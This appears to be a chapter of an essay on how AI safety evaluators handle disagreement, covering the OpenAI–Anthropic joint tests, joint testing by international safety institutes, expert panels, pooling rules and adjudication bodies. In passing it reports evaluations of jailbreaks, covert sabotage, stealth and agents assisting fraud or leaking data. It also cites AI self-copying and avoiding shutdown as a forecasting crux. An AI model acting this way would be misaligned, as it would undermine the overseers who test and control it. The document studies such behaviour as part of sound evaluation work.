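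The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same pair of judgements on situational awareness. They declined to put numbers on these judgements because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tasks measured the right thing. Aumann's theorem assumes that such differences in priors do not exist.

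The review did not settle the disagreement, and its design made that unlikely. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but the two sides had no sustained exchange. The reviewers write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sound way to counter a developer's confirmation bias but makes a favourable finding less likely, and they judged what may have been a research document by the standard for a deployment decision. Their main achievement was to replace a general doubt about the model with specific questions. DeepMind could quickly answer some of these, such as who would use the model, but not whether tests of behaviour can ever prove that an ability is absent.

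### Testing the same models together

Joint testing addresses disagreement earlier, by having several organisations test the same models and compare results. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests and published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran the same tests on their own models for comparison.

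The exercise was most informative about the tests. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, to see how well models resisted jailbreaks. An automatic grader scored the answers, and the Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a simulated landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader correctly passed it. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to apply them equally, and the grader failed it.

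OpenAI's correction is credible partly because it removed an apparent advantage of its own models. It also shows that some disputes take little work to settle. Two companies could have argued for months about whose models were safer, based on a difference that mostly disappeared when somebody read the answers.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found problems with Anthropic's test software, which was built around Claude and handled requests to use tools (programs that a model can call on) differently from OpenAI's own system. This difference almost certainly caused the clear errors in using tools that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6 percent of all transcripts. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to software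 that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

The choice of automated tester mattered too. Anthropic's main tester was a version of Claude that held long simulated conversations with each model. In those tests, o3 often behaved as well as the best Claude models or better. A second tester, also based on Claude, made many short attempts to obtain harmful material, and there o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. The two results are compatible because the testers looked for different things in different ways, but an evaluator who had run only one would have ranked the models with too much confidence.

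The companies could have agreed on every number from one set of tests and still disagreed about which model was better. OpenAI asked models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. Someone mainly worried about false information would prefer Claude, while someone who needs answers might prefer o3. More testing would measure this trade-off more precisely, but it wouldn't settle which side to choose.

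Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use may work better at scale. Reporting standards such as STREAM serve a similar purpose by calling for developers to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

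Government institutes have gone further towards a shared method, and their international network has run three joint testing exercises. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. A second followed in February 2025, according to AISI. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the network published first results from the third in July 2025.

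The second exercise tested whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI model judge the answers. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated those in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese on slightly different computing set-ups. Some human judges changed their verdict when they reread the same answer, and the institutes added a "not applicable" category for cases that fitted neither label.

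The third exercise gave the clearest figures on how often graders disagree. The institutes gave AI agents (models that act through tools) 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether they would assist fraud or leak sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge disagreed with the human verdict on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because the harm had not happened.

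These discrepancies are large compared with the effects the institutes wanted to measure. The better agent passed about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the other passed about 23 percent. The Korean team also tested models of different sizes, and in one family the larger model behaved worse than the smaller one on the fraud tasks. Seah and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real effect or a grading error.

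The human judges sometimes disagreed about the same case, so machine error cannot explain the whole discrepancy. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced such cases into "pass" or "fail", while others readily chose "not applicable". The institutes recommend agreeing on the criteria for ambiguous tasks before grading. That would make scores more consistent, but some criteria, such as failing every agent that sends a patient's name to a doctor, are rules about privacy that the test data cannot confirm or refute.

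### Asking opponents to design the test

Adversarial collaboration takes agreeing in advance further. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised it as an alternative to exchanges of hostile papers. The opponents state their rival claims precisely enough to test, then agree on a study that could distinguish between them. Before seeing any data, they write down what each claim predicts and what each result would mean. They then run the study and publish it together, including whatever they still dispute.

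The advance agreement matters because people can almost always explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. An evaluator whose favoured test finds no danger can call the test too easy, and a developer whose model fails can call it unrealistic. Each would find that harder after signing a statement that the test was fair. The method has worked on contested questions elsewhere. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes et al., 2025) used two preregistered US studies with 6,181 participants to test three rival accounts of how political ideology relates to people's willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence.

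The best-known attempt to settle disagreement about AI risk is the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in 2024. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. In April and May 2023 the researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

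The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy would stay at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
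| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halving of population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median forecast began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 167 times. The discussion caused little of even this modest change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

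The participants also searched for cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned participants would be reassured if there were no such finding, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

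Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer to this question would narrow the gap on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely the participants thought it was. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap in 2030 was about 21.5 percentage points, down from 22.7, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

Individual participants were a little more open to persuasion than this suggests. The researchers give the example of a concerned person whose forecast is 25 percent and who sees a 20 percent chance of some development. If it happened, she would drop to 6.2 percent, and if it didn't, she would rise to 29.7 percent. The weighted average of the two outcomes must be 25 percent, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower her forecast now. At least half of each group had at least one question that was roughly this informative or more so. But the two groups'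 most informative questions were usually different. The concerned cared most about progress in alignment research (work on preventing misalignment), and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. An answer that changed one group's forecasts would often leave the other's unchanged.

The researchers traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned reasoned from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These views are close to what Aumann would call different priors, and eight weeks of discussion hardly changed them.

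The study is a limited guide to disputes between evaluators. It had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, and staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to find the concerned group. All nine superforecasters were on the sceptical side, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of opinion. The study also asked about humanity's prospects over 77 years, a far broader question than whether one model is safe to release, so its participants' failure to agree does not mean that two evaluators would fail to agree about a hacking test.

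Later results from the 2022 tournament suggest another reason why resolving questions may not bring the two sides together. The groups had often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that later occurred. The site gets the tournament's date wrong, so this figure needs some caution. If the finding is right, it should make both groups less confident in their forecasts of AI progress. But because both underestimated progress, neither has much reason to think the other was right about catastrophe, and better forecasts of benchmark scores would not necessarily change that.

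### When evidence is enough

Evidence has settled disputes fastest when both sides were asking the same question and someone could check the answer within weeks. For example, OpenAI's staff could read the answers the automatic grader had marked wrong, and METR could compare Anthropic's summary of its survey with the replies. Time seriously limits anything more ambitious. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, while SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra before release. Reviewers can do some of the slow work beforehand, such as agreeing on definitions and pass marks, but they cannot test a model until it exists.

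Rare catastrophes are much harder to test for. If a model has probability *p* of causing a disaster each time it does a certain kind of task, the chance of seeing no disasters in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 156 tasks, the number that the institutes used in each language, would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1.9 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, all realistic enough to count. When evaluators can't run enough trials, they have to rely on theory and judgement, so their priors again affect their conclusions.

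People with different priors can still agree about what to do, however. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk that a model is dangerous at 0.12 percent, a concerned person puts it at 20 percent, and both would block a release if the risk were above 1 percent. At first they disagree about whether to release the model. Evidence that is 25 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous would lower the concerned person's estimate to just under 1 percent and the sceptic's to about 0.005 percent. Both would then accept the release, though their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 200. Evidence only about eight and a half times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe would lead both to refuse.

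This works only if the two assessors agree on how strong the evidence is. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's tests gave weak support for the claims that mattered most, while DeepMind thought its argument would hold for the near future. Two assessors who differ in that way can watch the same test and change their views by different amounts.

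## Combining the assessors' judgements

A decision about release usually has to be made before the assessors have finished arguing, and some disputes, like the one between the sceptical and concerned forecasters, hardly narrow even after weeks of discussion. If the panel combines the assessors' judgements by a rule it fixed beforehand, the decision-maker has something to act on in the meantime.

A stated rule is also harder to manipulate than a discussion. In a meeting, the most senior person may speak first and the rest may follow. An organiser may also go back only to the people whose answers are worrying, as Anthropic did in its February survey. When a panel publishes its rule and its members' estimates, anyone can redo the arithmetic. However, a developer that chooses the members and words the questions can still get much of what it wants without changing the rule.

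### Estimating in rounds

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, structures how a panel of experts makes its estimates before anyone combines them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. An organiser then circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for junior members to contradict a famous one, and for the famous member to back down.

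Recent work on AI risk uses a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the experts estimate individually, discuss the results as a group and then revise their estimates, and the organisers combine only the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for more than a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

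The exchange of reasons is the most valuable part, because it lets members share evidence that the others lack. But it may also lead members to move towards the group's figure simply because they have seen it, so a panel that converges has not necessarily become more accurate.

### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi doesn't specify how much weight each expert's final estimate should get. The obvious option is to weight them all equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke instead proposed what he called the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the procedure.

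For each of these "seed" questions, the expert names three figures, which she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the bins should catch about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ the share of true answers that landed in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ the share that should have. The organiser calculates

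*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

*T* is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, which the organiser reads from a chi-squared distribution. For example, three experts might each answer 20 seed questions. The first has 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in her four bins and scores 1. The second has 3, 7, 7 and 3 and scores about 0.10. The third has 5 in every bin, so half the true answers fell outside a range that should have held 90 percent of them, and he scores about 0.00014.

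An expert could protect his calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The organiser picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weight much more than informativeness does. In the example, the expert who scored 0.00014 would have to be about 7,000 times as informative as the best-calibrated one to get the same weight.

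*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to rely on a single reputable adviser. Overall, performance-weighted combinations of the experts' judgements were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

The benefit of the weights themselves is less certain. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. The paper objects that the comparison scored both methods with Cooke's own measure, on the same seed questions used to set his weights. A fairer test would compute the weights from some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Even that wouldn't show how well the panel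 does on its actual questions, since nobody knows those answers yet.

Small seed sets are another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The usual score also assumes that seeds are independent, but they often share a cause, as when an organiser asks about the same indicator in several regions. In Calleo's simulations, related seeds caused the score to reject up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three real social-science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

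AI evaluators would run into this problem immediately. The natural seed questions are about how earlier models scored on tests that the experts haven't seen, and the general pace of AI progress affects all of those scores together. An expert who misjudged only that pace would miss most of the answers in the same direction and seem very unreliable. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seeds has a remaining correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions. The seeds also can't be about AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so the weights would reward skill at predicting test scores. Equal weights are the safer default for now.

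### Expert panels on AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to use such a panel for AI. Most of its lead researchers work at SaferAI, a group that promotes numerical risk assessment. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark to one risk factor. The later study presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

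The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because even that required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person. They made their first estimates individually, met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread for quantities widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure a third the size of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average reported more uncertainty. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8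 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the outliers were as confident as the other experts.

Because the model multiplies its factors, differences between experts compound. If one expert's estimate is twice another's on each of four factors, their totals will differ 16-fold. Murray and colleagues combined the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, with equal probability, and using that expert's answers for every factor. The average of the resulting distribution was higher than at least three quarters of its values, so a minority of very high values determined the average.

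They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human panel's on average, but its quantity estimates were sometimes as much as 70 percent lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The other eight models use estimates from the simulated panel alone, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The five simulated experts share one language model's training and blind spots, so their closer agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Scalable Delphi*, which covers how to evaluate such panels, mentions an earlier experiment in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

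Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope instead that publishing figures for each factor will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. This is a more modest aim than settling a release decision, and a panel of nine people who agreed to take part is enough for it.

### How the pooling rule changes the verdict

Suppose three assessors put the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, and the developer has promised not to release any model above 5 percent. The simplest rule, linear pooling, takes the mean, which is 7.0 percent. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The three odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.25, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.0136, which converts back to a probability of 1.3 percent. With the same three estimates, the developer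 must withhold the model under linear pooling but may release it under logarithmic pooling.

| Rule for combining 0.1%, 1% and 20% | Result | Above the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | No |
| Median | 1% | No |
| Multiplying the evidence, if all three started from 5% | 0.09% | No |
| Multiplying the evidence, if all three started from 1% | 2.4% | No |
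| Multiplying the evidence, if all three started from 0.1% | 72% | Yes |

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule depends on what the numbers represent. The mean is correct when one of several accounts of the world is true and nobody knows which. If three assessors are equally likely to have the right account and one puts the risk at 20 percent, there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 20 percent, which alone adds 6.7 percentage points to the mean. A cautious decision-maker shouldn't disregard that possibility because the other two assessors gave lower estimates.

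The mean also preserves any probability on which all assessors agree. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) cites proofs that, among rules that always turn coherent probabilities into coherent probabilities, only linear pooling has this property and also treats every proposition separately in the same way. Logarithmic pooling can change a figure on which everyone agrees. Suppose one assessor sees a 9 percent chance that a model enables a disastrous cyberattack and a 1 percent chance that it enables a disastrous biological attack, while a colleague reverses the two figures. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, both assessors put the total at 10 percent, but logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes (cyber, biological, neither) gives a total of 6.25 percent.

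The case for logarithmic pooling starts from Bayes' rule, under which evidence multiplies the odds. Moving from 0.1 to 1 percent therefore takes roughly as much evidence as moving from 1 to 9 percent, but the first move barely changes the mean of the assessors' probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it as averaging their log-odds.

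Logarithmic pooling also gives the same answer whether the panel pools its judgements before or after it learns something new. Suppose a further test produces a result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Logarithmic pooling gives 12 percent in either order. Linear pooling gives 27 percent if the assessors update individually and then take the mean, but 43 percent if they take the mean first and update that. An organiser using linear pooling could therefore influence the result by choosing when to poll the panel.

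An assessor can manipulate either the mean or logarithmic pooling by misreporting. If the most worried assessor claims 60 percent instead of 20, the mean rises from 7.0 to 20.4 percent, while the logarithmic pool rises only to 2.4 percent. If the least worried assessor claims 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the mean stays at 7.0 percent, while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.3 percent. Neither misreport changes the median, but the median ignores how far away the extremes are, and the high extreme may matter most for a catastrophic risk.

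Both rules go wrong when the assessors hold separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose the two evaluators from the earlier example again start at 10 percent and run independent tests, but the model fails both. Each evaluator reports 31 percent, so any average is also 31 percent, but someone who saw both results would say 64 percent. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses a similar example with balls drawn from an urn, in which both observers correctly think an event is unlikely, but a person who hears both opinions should conclude that it is likely.

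The remedy in that case is to multiply the evidence instead of averaging the opinions. Tammet and colleagues show that this is correct if the assessors are calibrated, started from the same prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The table shows that the method is fragile when the prior is unknown. AI evaluators also tend to read the same developer's report, and multiplying would count that report once for each reader. Mongin points out that the problem disappears if the observers hear each other's opinions and revise their own before anyone combines them. Delphi's rounds serve this purpose, which is a better reason to use them than the hope of consensus.

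If members still disagree after such an exchange about which theory of the danger is right, as the sceptical and concerned forecasters did, the mean is the better rule for a safety limit. Logarithmic pooling is better suited to cases where assessors' estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. Because both rules are often defensible, a panel should choose one before it sees the estimates.

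### When a panel votes on verdicts

Many panels would find it more natural to vote on whether the model is safe. Suppose a panel agrees that the model is safe if either it cannot cause serious harm or its safeguards hold. Three auditors judge as follows.

| | Incapable of serious harm? | Safeguards hold? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditor B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor C | No | No | No |
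| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each auditor is consistent, but the panel votes 2 to 1 that the model is safe, 2 to 1 that it is capable of serious harm, and 2 to 1 that its safeguards would fail. The panel has therefore rejected each of the only two reasons for thinking the model safe. A developer could truthfully announce that most of its auditors found the model safe, and a critic could truthfully reply by citing the other two votes.

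Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma and prove that it isn't limited to majority voting. They show that no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgements if it meets three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of judgements, provided each member's own judgements are consistent, give no member special influence, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgements on that proposition.

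Each solution has a drawback. The panel can require a larger majority, but under List and Pettit's result, three linked propositions each need more than two-thirds support. In a panel of three that means unanimity, and these auditors would then reach no verdict on any of the propositions. The panel can let one member decide, but then its members no longer have an equal say. Or it can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but here that gives a verdict of "not safe", which two of the three auditors oppose.

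Voting on the premises is the best of these methods for a safety panel, because the panel can then defend its verdict with reasons that most of its members accept. List and Pettit warn that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. In AI evaluation, a safety case usually specifies them in advance.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A unanimous vote can be misleading, because assessors may all approve a release that someone with their average beliefs and average values would refuse. The two assessors who applied the release rule in the first section had cost ratios (*H*/*D*) of 99 and 9, and so limits of 1 and 10 percent. Suppose they now disagree about the danger as well, with the cautious one putting its probability at 0.5 percent and the tolerant one at 8 percent. Both approve, since each probability is below that assessor's own limit. But their average probability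 is 4.25 percent, and their average cost ratio is 54, which implies a limit of 1.8 percent, so an assessor with those averages would refuse.

Mongin calls agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs and values spurious unanimity. He was attacking the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, so should the group. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, while the rest want it because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do, and Mongin argues that their shared wish for it therefore gives an outsider no reason to build it, though it gives no reason to refuse either.

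Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. The paper responds by narrowing the Pareto principle, so that a group has to follow its members' shared preference only when they agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. It proves that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are each linear combinations of its members'. On this view, the panel should work out a belief and a set of values separately and then apply the release rule, even if this overturns a unanimous vote.

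One difficulty with applying this to the assessors is that their averaged limit depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Averaging *H*/*D* treats the loss from withholding a safe model as the same size for both people. Averaging *D*/*H* instead treats the harm from a dangerous model as the same size for both, and the limit becomes 5.7 percent, so the panel approves after all. The theorem does not determine which scale is right, because it does not specify how much each person's utilities should count.

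The other difficulty is private evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that even the narrowed principle can commit a group to a choice that every member would reject if they had properly shared what they knew. Two evaluators who both report 31 percent agree on the probability, so the principle requires the panel to follow their shared preference. If they had exchanged their test results, both would have reported 64 percent.

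Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a less demanding test, under which unanimity counts only if some single belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails because no single probability can make both men expect to win. The two assessors pass because both would approve if the risk were 0.5 percent. Their agreement is therefore more respectable than the duellists', but it doesn't make the release safe, because one of them believes the risk is 16 times as high.

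Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who all support a two-thirds rule because each side expects to have two-thirds of the votes. Panel members may likewise agree in advance on a pooling rule only because each expects it to favour her own view.

### What to ask the panel for

A panel avoids most of these problems if it collects a probability for each premise instead of a verdict. Suppose Auditor A in the table is 90 percent sure that the model is incapable, but thinks that if it is capable, there is only a 20 percent chance that its safeguards hold. Auditor B gives 20 and 90 percent, and Auditor C gives 20 percent for both. The model is unsafe if it is capable and its safeguards fail, so A and B each put the risk at 8 percent and C puts it at 64 percent. Averaging each premise across the auditors gives 43 percent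 for both, and a risk of 32 percent. Averaging their three conclusions gives 27 percent. Because the two methods give different results, the panel should choose one beforehand. With either method the risk is over 25 percent, which is important information that a 2-to-1 vote for "safe" leaves out.

The wording of the second question matters too, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be better at getting round its safeguards. The panel therefore can't treat the two premises as independent. It can account for the dependence by asking how likely the safeguards are to fail *if* the model is capable. Murray and colleagues similarly asked experts for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds once the previous step has succeeded.

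Judging the premises separately also lets a panel give members more weight on the questions they know best, which a vote on the overall verdict does not allow. If A specialises in measuring capabilities and B in breaking safeguards, the panel could give A more say on capability and B more on safeguards. A's 90 percent and B's 90 percent would then count for more, and the panel's risk estimate would fall well below 32 percent.

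The pool should exclude the cost ratio, meaning how many lost benefits are worth one averted disaster. Experts on hacking or biology have no special authority over that value judgement, and who should vote on it is a separate question. If an assessor submits only "approve", nobody can tell whether she thought the danger was remote or likely but acceptable, and no rule for combining verdicts can recover that information.

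## Giving someone the authority to decide

A panel's estimate doesn't bind anyone. A developer can ask ten experts for a probability, publish the average and release the model whatever the number is. Adjudication is supposed to solve this by giving someone the authority to make a binding decision.

The argument for giving someone the authority to decide is that otherwise the developer decides, because it controls the release date. If an evaluator still thinks a model is unsafe on that date, the developer can release it, even if the evaluator is right. AISI could not properly test OpenAI's final fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and OpenAI released the model anyway. METR thought Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, but Anthropic wrote the report and later chose which of METR's evidence the public could read.

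This default also weakens the other ways of handling disagreement. A developer that can release while the argument continues has little reason to answer a reviewer quickly, or to agree beforehand which result would change its mind. If someone could hold up the release, delay would cost the developer money, giving it a reason to produce the missing data.

Someone with the authority to decide can also settle some questions that experiments can't. METR and Anthropic measured "dramatic acceleration" from different baselines, and more data will not show which baseline the policy refers to. Someone has to choose the baseline, and it is better to do so clearly and in advance than to let the company choose after it has seen the results.

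### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to judge the scientific side of public controversies. He wanted to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, keep the judges apart from the advocates, and publish the judges' findings. A presidential advisory task force he chaired worked out a procedure in 1976, and the idea became known as the science court.

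Each side would appoint a case manager to argue for it. The judges would be able scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the answer. Each case manager would write a list of factual claims, and the opponent would accept or challenge each one. A mediator would try to reword the challenged claims so that both sides could accept them. The judges would then hear evidence and cross-examination on the claims still in dispute. They would publish their findings without recommending a policy.

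In a dispute about an AI model, such a court could rule on whether the model sabotages its work in more than one run in a hundred, but not on whether that rate is tolerable.

No government ever set up a permanent science court. The nearest attempt came in 1977, when Minnesota Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to settle a dispute over the health effects of a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the line wanted the court to consider wider questions, such as whether the line was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms. Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values as cleanly as Kantrowitz hoped. They also feared a court's findings would carry more authority than the evidence deserved.

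The proposal was also weak in practice because nobody had to take part. A side that expects to win under the existing arrangements gains little by risking a public defeat. An AI developer with a release date would be in that position, so a voluntary court would probably hear only disputes that developers expected to win. The exchange of claims could still be useful without a court, because it would show both sides how much they already agreed on before anyone paid for a hearing.

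### Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a procedure for disputes between its staff and management. An employee who objects to a draft document can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee who still objects can submit a "differing professional opinion". A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps.

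The NRC expects the employee to raise the matter informally first. If that fails, the employee files a written statement describing the agency's position, the objection to it, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and alternatives. The employee can also suggest panel members. A programme manager screens the statement and may try to broker a quick agreement.

If there is no agreement, a panel reviews the case. It normally has three members, including someone from the dissenter's list if the dissenter has provided one. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and no member should have authority over the dissenter. The panel and the dissenter agree on a short summary of the issues, and the panel reviews only those issues. It is supposed to ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

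The panel reports to a senior manager, typically the director of the office the NRC has assigned the case to. The manager can reject the panel's conclusions but must give the dissenter a decision and the reasons for it. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

| Step | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
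| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try for a quick agreement | 10 after screening |
| Set up the panel | 10 |
| Panel reports | 75 after its appointment |
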